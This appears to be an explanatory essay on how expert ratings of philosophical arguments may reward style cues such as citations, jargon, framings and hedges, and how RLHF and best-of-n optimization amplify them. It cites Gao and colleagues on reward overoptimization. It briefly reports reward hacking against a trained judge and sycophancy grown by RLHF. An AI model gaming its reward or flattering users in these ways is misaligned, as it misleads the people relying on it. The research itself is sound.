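One position text claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers since Hume have thought impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, yet both premises appear only to describe Aunt Dahlia's beliefs.

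One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, since somebody can report a moral belief without making a moral claim. Three raters gave the critique overall ratings of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05. Another critique opens with the same sentence but finds the hidden "ought" in the second premise. For the argument to work, that premise must imply that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00.

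Claude Opus 4, a leading Anthropic model in 2025, gave the mistaken critique 0.9. In its reasoning, it credited the critique with catching a well-known fallacy, smuggling an "ought" into the premises. Philosophers often make that charge against attempts to bridge the is-ought gap, and they are often right, so the critique resembles many good ones. Cooper and colleagues attribute the error to the model reaching a conclusion without much thought. The case illustrates a large perception error well, because the two critiques are nearly as far apart in soundness as the scale allows and the difference depends on which premise the argument relies on. The team only prompted Opus 4 and didn't train it on the ratings, so the case isn't evidence that a model learned fashion from experts.

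The team compared models on pairs of critiques of the same position. If a model ranks a pair in the opposite order to Emery Cooper, the main rater, its error is the difference between her two overall ratings. Reversing critiques she rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02. GPT-5 had the lowest average error, at 0.080, while random scores had an error of 0.173. If comparisons are weighted by the difference in her ratings, random scores get half of them wrong and GPT-5 gets a little under a quarter wrong.

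Letting the models reason at length before giving a rating made little difference. The team's best guess was that developers mostly train this kind of reasoning on mathematics and programming, and that the training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. Reasoning may be starting to help. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a later post about the same dataset, reports a small test in which Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.065 when it answered immediately and 0.050 when it reasoned first.

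### Good scores for the wrong reasons

Language models wrote about half of the 951 critiques, and these are disproportionately weak. The long critiques that the team wrote have a distinct style and are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues therefore suspect that a model could perform well on the dataset "in meaningless ways", by learning to recognise these two kinds of text.

The warning describes the mechanism behind the table above. In this dataset, the style of a few researchers correlates positively with soundness, and the style of a chatbot correlates negatively. A reward model that was bad at assessing arguments would predict the ratings better by rewarding the first style and penalising the second, even if the raters had considered only the arguments. The team hides the source of each critique from the raters, but that only protects against the raters' own bias, and only partly,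 since they can often tell when a language model wrote the text.

Some of the team's choices weaken the correlation between style and soundness. They generated many critiques with language models and added some on which their best automated judges disagreed, and others that those judges rated highly, whether or not the judges were right. A fluent critique that a judge rated highly but Cooper gave a zero is an example of good style without soundness. But many positions still have only one critique, or only bad ones, so the dataset offers few chances to compare a good and a bad critique of the same position.

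### What the rubric keeps out

Fashion may influence the score less when a rubric has separate ratings than when the rater just chooses between two texts. Several of the rubric's rules exclude particular cues from the strength rating. A critique of dualism that only reports that most philosophers reject it gets a strength of zero. A critique that says "X is wrong" is rated no stronger than one that gives the same reasons and says "X may not hold". A remark that the position ignores the "nuanced complexities" of an issue counts as dead weight unless the critique names them.

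The rubric also defines the numbers in a way that has little to do with taste. A rater has to imagine somebody who found the position compelling and estimate how much the critique should reduce that person's confidence, which is close to estimating how much insight the critique contains. If strength times centrality is 0.25, the critique should reduce that confidence by a quarter.

A critique can also score well on one dimension and badly on another. All three raters gave the mistaken critique about Aunt Dahlia a perfect 1.00 for clarity and almost nothing for strength. A philosopher who only picks the better critique can't record that the worse one was very clear. A reward model trained to predict each rating separately would see many examples of clearly written critiques with weak arguments.

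The overall rating is less protected from fashion. Under the rubric, raters start from strength times centrality and then adjust, and they can raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6 for insight and good writing. The overall rating is also the one people mostly use: Cooper's overall ratings determine the errors for GPT-5 and the other models, and the benchmark scores that Epoch AI reports are correlations with the experts' overall ratings. Strength and centrality are hard to use separately because raters often can't say whether a critique makes a strong point against a minor claim or a weak point against a major one, so the team relies only on their product.

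A rubric can reduce φ, the bias in the raters' own marks, but the raters weren't the cause of the problem in the derivation. A rubric doesn't change which styles happen to accompany good arguments in the data, or what the base model already favoured.

### A small circle of raters

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Five other people rated between 25 and 211 each, mostly to check her ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the dataset had grown to 2,140 ratings of 1,461 critiques, and Cooper had rated all but 16 of them. One careful rater is more consistent than a crowd, but a reward model fitted to these ratings would mostly learn to predict what one person thinks of an argument. If she has a taste she hasn't noticed, the other raters' ratings are too few to offset it.

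The checks are encouraging as far as they go. Caspar Oesterheld and Cooper each rated 209 critiques. On a measure that combines the ratings, Oesterheld's differed from Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.139, while GPT-5's differed from Cooper's by 0.208. For 52 of the critiques, four raters first worked independently, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. They were told not to change a rating just because others disagreed. The great majority of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. The raters came to agree closely on the strength of one critique while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was true, which is good evidence that people can judge an argument separately from its conclusion.

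The raters' agreement is weaker evidence against fashion, because four of the six are colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and their agreement could reflect shared taste as easily as shared insight. One lasting disagreement concerned a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free. The critique compares somebody born without legs to somebody whose government removed them at birth, and argues that both are equally unfree to walk. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on how compelling the raters found the example. Differing intuitions like these caused far fewer disagreements than differing interpretations of a text. But Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ with other raters.

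They also describe a case in which the rating depends on what the rater has read. A position text argues that selecting a deaf child through IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to a person-affecting view, roughly the idea that an act is only bad if it is bad for somebody in particular. The selected child would otherwise not have existed, so it is hard to say that anybody is worse off. Many people find such views intuitive, which makes the critique look strong, but somebody who knows the standard objections to them would rate it lower. The raters tried to balance the intuitive appeal against the objections but didn't always agree on how. A philosopher from a school where those objections never caught on would presumably rate the critique higher than they did, and the rubric doesn't determine who is right.

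### A judge trained on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to turn these ratings into something like a reward model by training Qwen 3.6-27B, a medium-sized open model, to read a position and a critique and immediately give a single rating. That rating is for how good the critique is overall, so the training doesn't use the separate ratings for strength and centrality. The trained judge improved on all five splits of the data into training and test sets, and closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8. In a follow-up with longer training on only 262 critiques, the ranking error on unseen critiques fell from 0.111 to 0.053.

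Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the expert had rated 58 model-written critiques and 42 human-written ones at 0.1 or lower. The original model rated 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none of these critiques that high. The original model may have given high ratings for fluent, confident prose. But the team had used automated judges to help select many of the model-written critiques, so those critiques may also have been unusually likely to be overrated by such judges.

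If the first explanation is correct, a few hundred expert ratings were enough to correct one of the original model's biases, while the biases towards love and freedom remained after tens of thousands of comparisons. This may be because the ratings directly contradicted the preference for fluent nonsense, while ordinary preference data seldom bear on whether love is greater than freedom. An expert dataset might therefore correct only the biases it happens to test.

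Nobody has yet trained a policy against this judge. According to the post, reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better, will probably be a major challenge. The judge was tested for whether it had merely memorised the wording of the training texts. It kept its advantage over the original model when the critiques were paraphrased and, after longer training, kept a similar advantage when they were translated into Mandarin. But as the post notes, the judge could still rely on superficial cues that survive paraphrasing. Most of the fashion cues that matter in philosophy would survive it. For example, a needless citation of Parfit or a needless "arguably" would carry over into a Mandarin translation.

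## Framings, citations, jargon and hedging as cues of quality

Psychologists test whether a cue like the Parfit citation sways readers by adding something to a text that can't make it any better and seeing whether people rate it higher. AI researchers now run similar experiments on reward models and on model judges, which are language models that developers use to compare or grade answers. Few of the people in these experiments were philosophers, and the texts were mostly about science, health or general knowledge, so the evidence about philosophy is indirect.

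### Citations and authority

A citation can be useful even when no premise depends on it. It can direct the reader to the best version of an objection, give credit, and show that the author isn't presenting an old idea as new. Trusting a published author can also be reasonable. Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, interviewed 21 professional philosophers at 14 American departments. One reason given for such trust was that people who publish on a problem have usually spent a lot of time on it, so philosophers may read them more charitably.

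The benefits of citation mostly depend on the author having read what she cites. A graduate student usually has, if only because someone might ask her about it. Joel Feinberg wrote about harming the dead, and a language model can put his name beside a claim on that subject because the two often occur together in its training text. It can also invent a reference.

In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) showed 10,195 people in 24 countries meaningless statements, one attributed to a scientist and one to a spiritual guru. On a seven-point scale, people rated the scientist's statement 0.70 points more credible on average (95% interval 0.60 to 0.79), and they rated it higher in every country. The gap could come from trust in scientists, distrust of gurus, or both.

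The gap also varied with the reader's religiosity, shrinking by 0.21 points for each standard deviation increase, mainly because more religious readers rated the guru higher. The names that impress philosophers presumably vary with their schools in a similar way. But these readers could judge only by the source, since the statements were meaningless. A philosopher reading a real argument can check at least some of it, so a name should influence her less.

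Professional reviewers are a closer match to expert raters. In 1982, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took twelve published psychology articles by authors at prestigious departments, replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted the articles to the journals that had published them. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine. This is not strong evidence that the prestigious names had helped the first time, because the journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions, or about seven out of nine, and nobody resubmitted the articles under their original names for comparison.

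Model judges respond to labels too. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and a Gemini model compared pairs of texts labelled with their supposed origin. For creative writing, swapping the "human" and "LLM" labels shifted verdicts towards the text labelled "human", by 16% for GPT-4o and 22% for Gemini. For everyday questions, where some answers were labelled "expert", GPT-4o favoured experts most, followed by humans, language models and unknown authors. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current judges may behave differently. Developers can also hide such labels from a judge, whereas a citation is part of the text.

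Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested how citations affect seven models, using 220,564 prompts. They paired true and false claims in general knowledge, science, law and medicine with real and fabricated citations. Adding either kind of citation consistently made the models hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) more often. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. Deference to the citation can't by itself explain that, because a model that trusted the citation would have accepted the true claim. Perhaps the models went on to describe the invented source as if it existed.

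The prestige of the venue made almost no difference, which is mildly reassuring. But Khurana and colleagues varied the authors' apparent nationality but not their fame, so the result is little evidence about the effect of a name like Parfit's. They also measured the models' own answers, and a model that makes more mistakes after reading a citation won't necessarily give higher marks to essays that contain one.

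*BiasScope* (2026) defines the corresponding fault in grading, authority bias, as relying too heavily on famous people, institutions, cited literature or phrases such as "experts believe", while disregarding whether the content is logical, accurate or relevant. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) sets out a demanding test for this bias. A language model adds one or two invented citations and some scholarly jargon to wrong answers, keeping the factual claim the same, and rewrites correct answers to sound casual or hedged. The test is a good way to find out whether a judge can be fooled, but it is less useful for finding out what fooled the judge, because citations, jargon and hedging all change at once.

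In philosophy, a fair comparison of citations would change less. Here is a short argument without any names:

> Breaking a promise to a friend wrongs her even if she never finds out. So the fact that the dead can't find out about a broken promise doesn't show that breaking it can't wrong them.

And here it is with two:

> As readers of Parfit and Feinberg will recognise, someone who breaks a promise to a friend wrongs her even if she never finds out. So the fact that the dead can't find out about a broken promise doesn't show that breaking it can't wrong them.

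Anyone who doubts the first sentence needs an argument or an example, and the second version contains neither. The citation would have helped if it had included where and how Feinberg defends the claim.

### Jargon

Technical terms can rule out readings that ordinary words leave open. In conversation, people call a point "valid" when they think it is good, but to a logician, an argument is valid if its conclusion can't be false when its premises are true. A reader who knows this can look for a counterexample. It is also easy to replace plain words with technical ones without making a claim more precise. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where a remark that exercise helps with blood pressure and weight is reworded so that healthy blood pressure becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis".

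*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether a meaningless equation changes how people judge the quality of research. Two hundred people with postgraduate degrees rated two published abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and one about the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson randomly chose one of the abstracts and added a sentence that presented an equation as a model of "sequential effects". Neither abstract mentions such effects, and the equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times.

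| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The gain of 6.6 points in the humanities and social sciences is modest, about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was at least as strong among participants who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Most participants had only a master's degree, and they earned fifty cents for about five minutes' work, so a professional philosopher with more time might do better.

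A better-known experiment, by Deena Weisberg and colleagues in 2008, used irrelevant neuroscience. One of its examples is the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact that they know themselves. A good explanation is that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. A bad one, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, only restates the finding. Some participants read an explanation with an added remark about brain scans and the frontal lobe. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* points out that such remarks mostly restated the description of the finding in neuroscientific terms.

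The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding neuroscience to the explanations raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad ones. It did not raise the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it made them less satisfied with good ones.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the study online with 430 people, 84 of whom had a doctorate or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field. Again, the added neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. But expertise didn't significantly improve how well people told good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and even some experts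 gave high ratings to explanations that explained nothing. Experts can apparently learn to distrust a cue without getting much better at judging the explanation itself.

The effect also depends on the example. Väth and colleagues gave the curse-of-knowledge explanations to 887 students over the years, who rated the good explanation higher without the neuroscience (0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2) than with it (0.28). The researchers cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild effect on laypeople.

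Neuroscience may add appeal partly by making an explanation longer. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* reports that, in a study with 322 participants, people also found longer explanations more satisfying. But Väth and colleagues cite several studies in which length alone didn't explain the appeal of neuroscience.

A related claim, that pictures of brains make a text more credible, has less support. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on this finding, failed, and then ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists several other studies that failed to reproduce it. Not every sign of prestige sways readers, so a reward model's response to each cue has to be measured separately.

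At least one experiment of this kind included philosophers. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) recruited 580 people with graduate training in philosophy or one of six sciences, and asked them to judge scientific explanations, some with irrelevant details from a more basic science, such as chemistry in a biological explanation. Väth and colleagues report that these experts gave good explanations an average rating of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66, a far wider gap than they found in their own study. Because those averages combine several fields and concern scientific explanations, they don't show how philosophers respond to philosophical jargon.

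These experiments suggest but don't prove that expertise helps mostly within one's own field. If so, "trained in philosophy" may be too broad a qualification for a rater. An ethicist comparing two answers about infinite utilities may be no better at judging the measure theory in them than Eriksson's social scientists were at judging his equation. But a developer who needs tens of thousands of comparisons will be tempted to give ethicists such pairs.

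Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how reward models respond to jargon. They rewrote answers to 100 questions to contain more jargon, keeping the length roughly the same, and asked three people to compare the two versions of each answer. Four reward models scored the same pairs. On average, the models disagreed with the majority of the human raters on more than half of the pairs.

These reward models may have learned to favor jargon from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. If jargon were the only difference between the answers, that rate would correspond to a small bonus of about 0.18 under the Bradley-Terry formula. But a reward model always gives the same text the same score, so when two answers differ only in jargon, even a bonus of 0.01 makes the one with jargon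 win every time. Counting wins therefore exaggerates how much jargon raises the score.

This also complicates a comparison by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Across the five features they studied, which include length and flattery, a feature's presence had an average correlation of 0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The correlation with people's choices could be weaker partly because people are inconsistent and reward models aren't, but inconsistency can't explain the opposite signs. When the feature was isolated, people tended slightly to dislike what the reward models favoured.

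The team then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the worse answer had the added jargon. The models' disagreement with people about jargon fell by 17.1 percentage points, and their scores on a standard test of reward models barely changed. Breaking the correlation between a cue and quality in the training data therefore seems to reduce the bias, at least when someone has already identified the cue.

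Philosophical jargon is harder to catch than "hemodynamic homeostasis" because most of it is legitimate somewhere. Take a plain argument about lying:

> Someone who takes money to keep quiet about a crack in a bridge hasn't lied, because she hasn't said anything. She may still have deceived people, since they will take her silence to mean that the bridge is safe. So not all deception is lying.

The same argument can sound more professional:

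> An agent who accepts remuneration for her silence about a crack in a bridge hasn't lied, because she has performed no assertoric speech act. She may still have induced false doxastic states, since others will take her silence to implicate that the bridge is safe. So the extension of "deception" isn't exhausted by that of "lying".

In this passage, "assertoric speech act" just means "she said something." The term would be useful if the author went on to ask whether a nod or a signature can be a lie.

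### Framings

A framing determines what kind of question the reader is facing, and so what would count as an answer. Suppose two children want the same cake. If the question is what each of them deserves, their parents may have to consider who did the washing-up. If the question is which procedure is fair, one child can cut and the other choose, so that each can be sure of getting what she considers at least half. The second framing is valuable because it makes this solution available. But an author can also claim that a problem is "really" about something philosophers currently find exciting, and then make the same argument she would have made without that framing.

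The neuroscience experiments are partly about framing, because a remark about the frontal lobe recasts a question about people as one about brains. Väth and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which people in several disciplines preferred explanations with irrelevant references to a more basic science. The same recasting is popular in parts of philosophy, where an author may present a puzzle about weakness of will as one about competing neural systems. Some philosophers may well overrate this framing, while others, who distrust reduction, underrate it. Averaging their choices could then give the framing a bonus near zero, which describes neither group.

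*The Silent Judge* also tested whether date labels affect model judges. In each pair, one text was labelled as new, from 2025, and the other as old, from 1950. The judges consistently favoured the text labelled as new. On the creative writing, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4%. Dates can be relevant to quality in medicine or computing, but they shouldn't matter much for a story.

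This is weak evidence about philosophy, because a date on a label isn't a framing. But the topics an answer discusses can also suggest a date. A language model probably associates sense-data with work from around 1950, and conceptual engineering, the project of improving our concepts, with recent work. A judge that associates recent work with quality could therefore favour an answer about conceptual engineering even with the label removed.

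Familiar conclusions could also mislead a judge. *BiasScope* describes a "fallacy-oversight" bias, in which a model judge checks only whether the final conclusion is correct and misses faults in the reasoning, such as equivocation or circularity. It may then overrate bad arguments for true conclusions and underrate good arguments for false ones. On a conceptual question, the judge would have to rely on whatever its training text treats as correct, which is likely to be the most common position or objection. Claude Opus 4 gave a high rating to the critique that Aunt Dahlia's first premise contained a hidden "ought", which fits this description, though one case can't establish a general bias.

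A metaphysician might currently frame all sorts of questions in terms of grounding, the relation between a fact and the more basic facts that make it true. Here is an argument that doesn't:

> A comedian can't improve a bad joke by paying people to laugh at it, so laughter isn't what makes a joke funny.

Here is one that does:

> The debate about humour is best understood as a debate about grounding. If laughter grounded a joke's funniness, a comedian could improve a bad joke by paying people to laugh at it. He can't, so laughter doesn't ground a joke's funniness.

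Anyone resisting the argument should probably say that only sincere laughter counts. That reply works equally well against both versions, but the second version might distract the reader with the question of whether grounding is transitive. That version also seems to connect the joke to a large and serious literature, and a rater who admires that literature might rate the passage more highly because of the connection.

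### Hedges

An author has to find the weak point in her argument before she can hedge in proportion to the evidence. A policy can add "perhaps" without doing this, so it can learn to add the word to every claim or to none.

Experiments suggest that current reward models would teach a language model not to hedge. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models on questions with known answers, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five significantly favoured wrong answers without the phrase over wrong answers with it. When only the correct answer had the phrase, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

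Model judges showed the same bias two years earlier. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge tested, including GPT-4o, gave lower scores to answers with phrases about the author's confidence, especially phrases expressing uncertainty. Answers written in an assertive style would have scored better with all of them, whether or not the author had grounds for the confidence.

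But reward models don't penalise every way of avoiding commitment. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested vagueness, meaning answers that make many general claims instead of a few specific ones. A vague answer might say, "Exercise supports health and enhances well-being." Their reward models favoured the vague versions far more often than people did, and their rankings differed from the majority's choice on more than half of the pairs. The team suggests that vague statements may go unpenalised in training data because they are harder to prove wrong. Vagueness protects the author in the same way as strategic hedging, but it sounds confident. A policy trained on such scores might stop saying "I'm not sure" while still avoiding claims that could be refuted.

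Philosophers might react to hedging differently from other readers. Journal referees look for counterexamples, and an author can protect a claim from a single counterexample by writing "most" instead of "all". Academic training could therefore teach philosophers to see qualifications as signs of care. On the other hand, the philosophers whom Ye and colleagues interviewed described the language models of the time as "bland", "anodyne" and "cowardly", and complained that they were too neutral and detached. The interviews were about whether language models are useful for thinking, and did not measure how hedging changes ratings.

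The two reactions are compatible. A philosopher may dislike an answer that refuses to take a side and still reward one that takes a side with qualifications. She may also hold a chatbot and a colleague to different standards.

Whether hedging raises an author's expected approval depends on how much her readers punish errors and how much they dislike hedges. Suppose a hedge saves her s points of approval if somebody finds a counterexample to her claim, and loses her c points if nobody does. If the probability that nobody finds one is p, the hedge raises her expected approval when (1 − p)s is greater than pc, or equivalently when p is below s/(s + c). Among readers who punish errors severely and barely mind hedges, s might be 3 and c might be 1, so she should hedge any claim with less than a 75% chance of surviving. Among readers who want a clear answer and rarely check it, the values might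 be reversed, and she should hedge only below 25%. She should therefore hedge a claim with a 60% chance of surviving when writing for the first group but not for the second, even though her evidence is the same.

Hedges can follow fashion. Readers look harder for counterexamples to claims they dislike, so an author who wants approval will hedge unpopular claims and state popular ones flatly. An author who hedges in proportion to the evidence will show this pattern only if the popular claims are better supported.

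A reward model trained on the choices of error-averse philosophers could therefore reward hedges, even though existing reward models penalise them. The direction of a bias can evidently change with the training data. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured long-winded answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove that preference, penalised them.

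A hedge should raise the score of some answers and lower the score of others. For questions with answers, Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model should rank direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers. On conceptual questions, the strength of the support has to replace correctness, so a hedge should lower the score of a claim that the argument firmly establishes and raise the score of one that it barely supports. If rewriting tests show that a hedge changes the score by the same amount in both cases, the reward model is responding only to the hedging words.

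Reward models may already have some ability to make this distinction. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to expressed uncertainty, and removed it. Every model then favoured direct answers on questions where it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged answers on questions where it had ranked them wrongly. It isn't clear that this would work in philosophy, because a model that can tell correct answers from wrong ones on factual questions may not be able to tell strong arguments from weak ones.

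Counting hedges can't replace a test of this sort, just as a list of suspicious words can't identify needless jargon. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses word lists to measure hedging in models' moral explanations. One list includes "perhaps", "might" and "unclear", and another includes confident words such as "obviously". These lists can show that one model hedges more than another, but they would miss a hedge that states a condition.

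Consider an argument about imagination:

> Some people say they can't form mental images, and they can still plan a journey. So planning a journey doesn't require mental images.

A cautious author might write:

> It seems that some people say they can't form mental images, and they can arguably still plan a journey. So perhaps planning a journey doesn't, in some sense, require mental images.

There is little doubt that some people say this, or that they can plan journeys, so "it seems" and "arguably" hedge the wrong claims. The weak point is that these people may form images without noticing them. Adding "if they are right about their own minds" to the first version would show the reader which assumption to question, without needlessly weakening the rest of the argument.

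## What optimization does to a reward that partly tracks fashion

The bonus of 0.4 for citing Parfit reflects a mild preference, since the philosopher chose the answer with the citation only 60 times out of 100. But a policy trained on that score may cite Parfit in far more than 60% of its answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain why in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, but most of their mathematics applies to any trait. When developers use a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(reward / penalty weight), then rescales the results to add up to one. With a penalty weight of 0.2, a bonus of 0.4 therefore multiplies the odds of a citation by e², or about 7.4.

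Suppose the starting model cites Parfit needlessly in a tenth of its answers, and these answers otherwise score the same as the rest.

| Penalty weight | Odds of a citation multiplied by | Answers with the citation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 99.7% |

The preference behind the bonus is equally mild in every row. Dividing the reward by 0.2 makes every gap five times as large, and a rater with gaps that large would choose the citation 88% of the time.

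A trait can only grow in this way if the starting model's answers differ in it, so optimization won't amplify mentions of Parfit in a model that never mentions him. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, Shapira and colleagues show that the change is proportional to the share of answers with the trait times the share without it. Where answers do differ, the trait becomes more common exactly when it goes with higher rewards (after the exponential weighting) among the starting model's own answers. This can happen even if the reward model doesn't respond to the trait itself. If a model's fashionable answers also happen to be its soundest, rewarding soundness alone will make it more fashionable.

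The team tested this on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that corrected the mistake. When the team sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This supports the formula's prediction about the direction of the change, but the sizes it predicts are less certain because real training only approximates the ideal policy.

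### The rise and fall of a gold reward

The citation example concerns only how common a trait becomes. To find out what happens to quality, researchers need a gold reward, and human verdicts are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from OpenAI's earlier work on following instructions. This model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as the preferred one. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels to serve as proxies.

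They optimized against the proxies with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

The researchers looked for formulas that fit the gold reward R. They measured the distance from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and set R to zero at the start:

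Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are numbers fitted to the data. A larger α means a faster initial rise, and a larger β means that further optimization does more damage. The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, and for reinforcement learning it is α − β log d − β. Solving for d, and then putting the result back into the formulas, gives:

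| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

The best-of-n score peaks at a distance of α/(2β), which a caption in the paper wrongly gives as the maximum score. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice that distance, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak.

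Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had only seen results for up to a thousand answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to sixty thousand. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this extended the formula from a divergence of about 5.9 to about 10. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

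The curves are averages over many questions, and results on single questions are much messier. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Out of a hundred, its top answer was about a tornado's swirling cloud, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Out of thirty thousand, its top answer was about potholes, and the gold reward was back up to 0.55. A developer who reads only a few of a policy's answers could easily misjudge which side of the peak the policy is on.

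Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold reward fell more slowly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty made training stop earlier on the same curve but did not produce a better curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. A developer who relies on the penalty therefore still needs a gold reward to find where the curve peaks.

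In this experiment, the labels always agreed with the gold reward, so the fall came entirely from how the proxies scored the answers. This is like having experts who judge only soundness and a reward model that measures it badly. Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out another problem, the gap between what labellers choose and what people really want. A taste for fashion among the experts would create such a gap.

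### Later measurements

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons to make the winning answers more likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimization happens there too. With GPT-4's verdicts as the gold reward, the logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. A curve quadratic in d, like the one for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the logarithmic formula, so these results don't favour one over the other.

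The same experiments included a correction for length, one of the best-known cues. It changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it didn't reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. Correcting for citations in philosophy might similarly leave a policy with many other cues to exploit. Smaller models relied more on length, as one would expect if models that are worse at detecting quality depend more on obvious features.

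Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons improved the gold reward, but they couldn't state a simple rule for the improvement. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The smaller of log M and K limits the gain, so increasing only the data or only the optimization eventually stops helping.

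They tested the part of the rule that concerns data. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The pattern was the same with larger proxies and with noisy labels. They didn't test human preferences, and they selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy.

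If the rule held for philosophy, collecting more expert comparisons would soon help very little. Collecting 100,000 comparisons instead of 10,000 would take the experts ten times as long, but it would raise the logarithm of M by only a quarter and the achievable gain by about 12%.

Even this may be optimistic, because in the theory behind the rule, each answer's quality is independent of every other's. That leaves no shared feature, such as a famous name, for a reward model to mistake for quality. The theory gives an upper limit on how much good the comparisons can do, but it doesn't describe the harm from a bias that affects thousands of answers at once.

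### Drafts that vary in soundness and fashion

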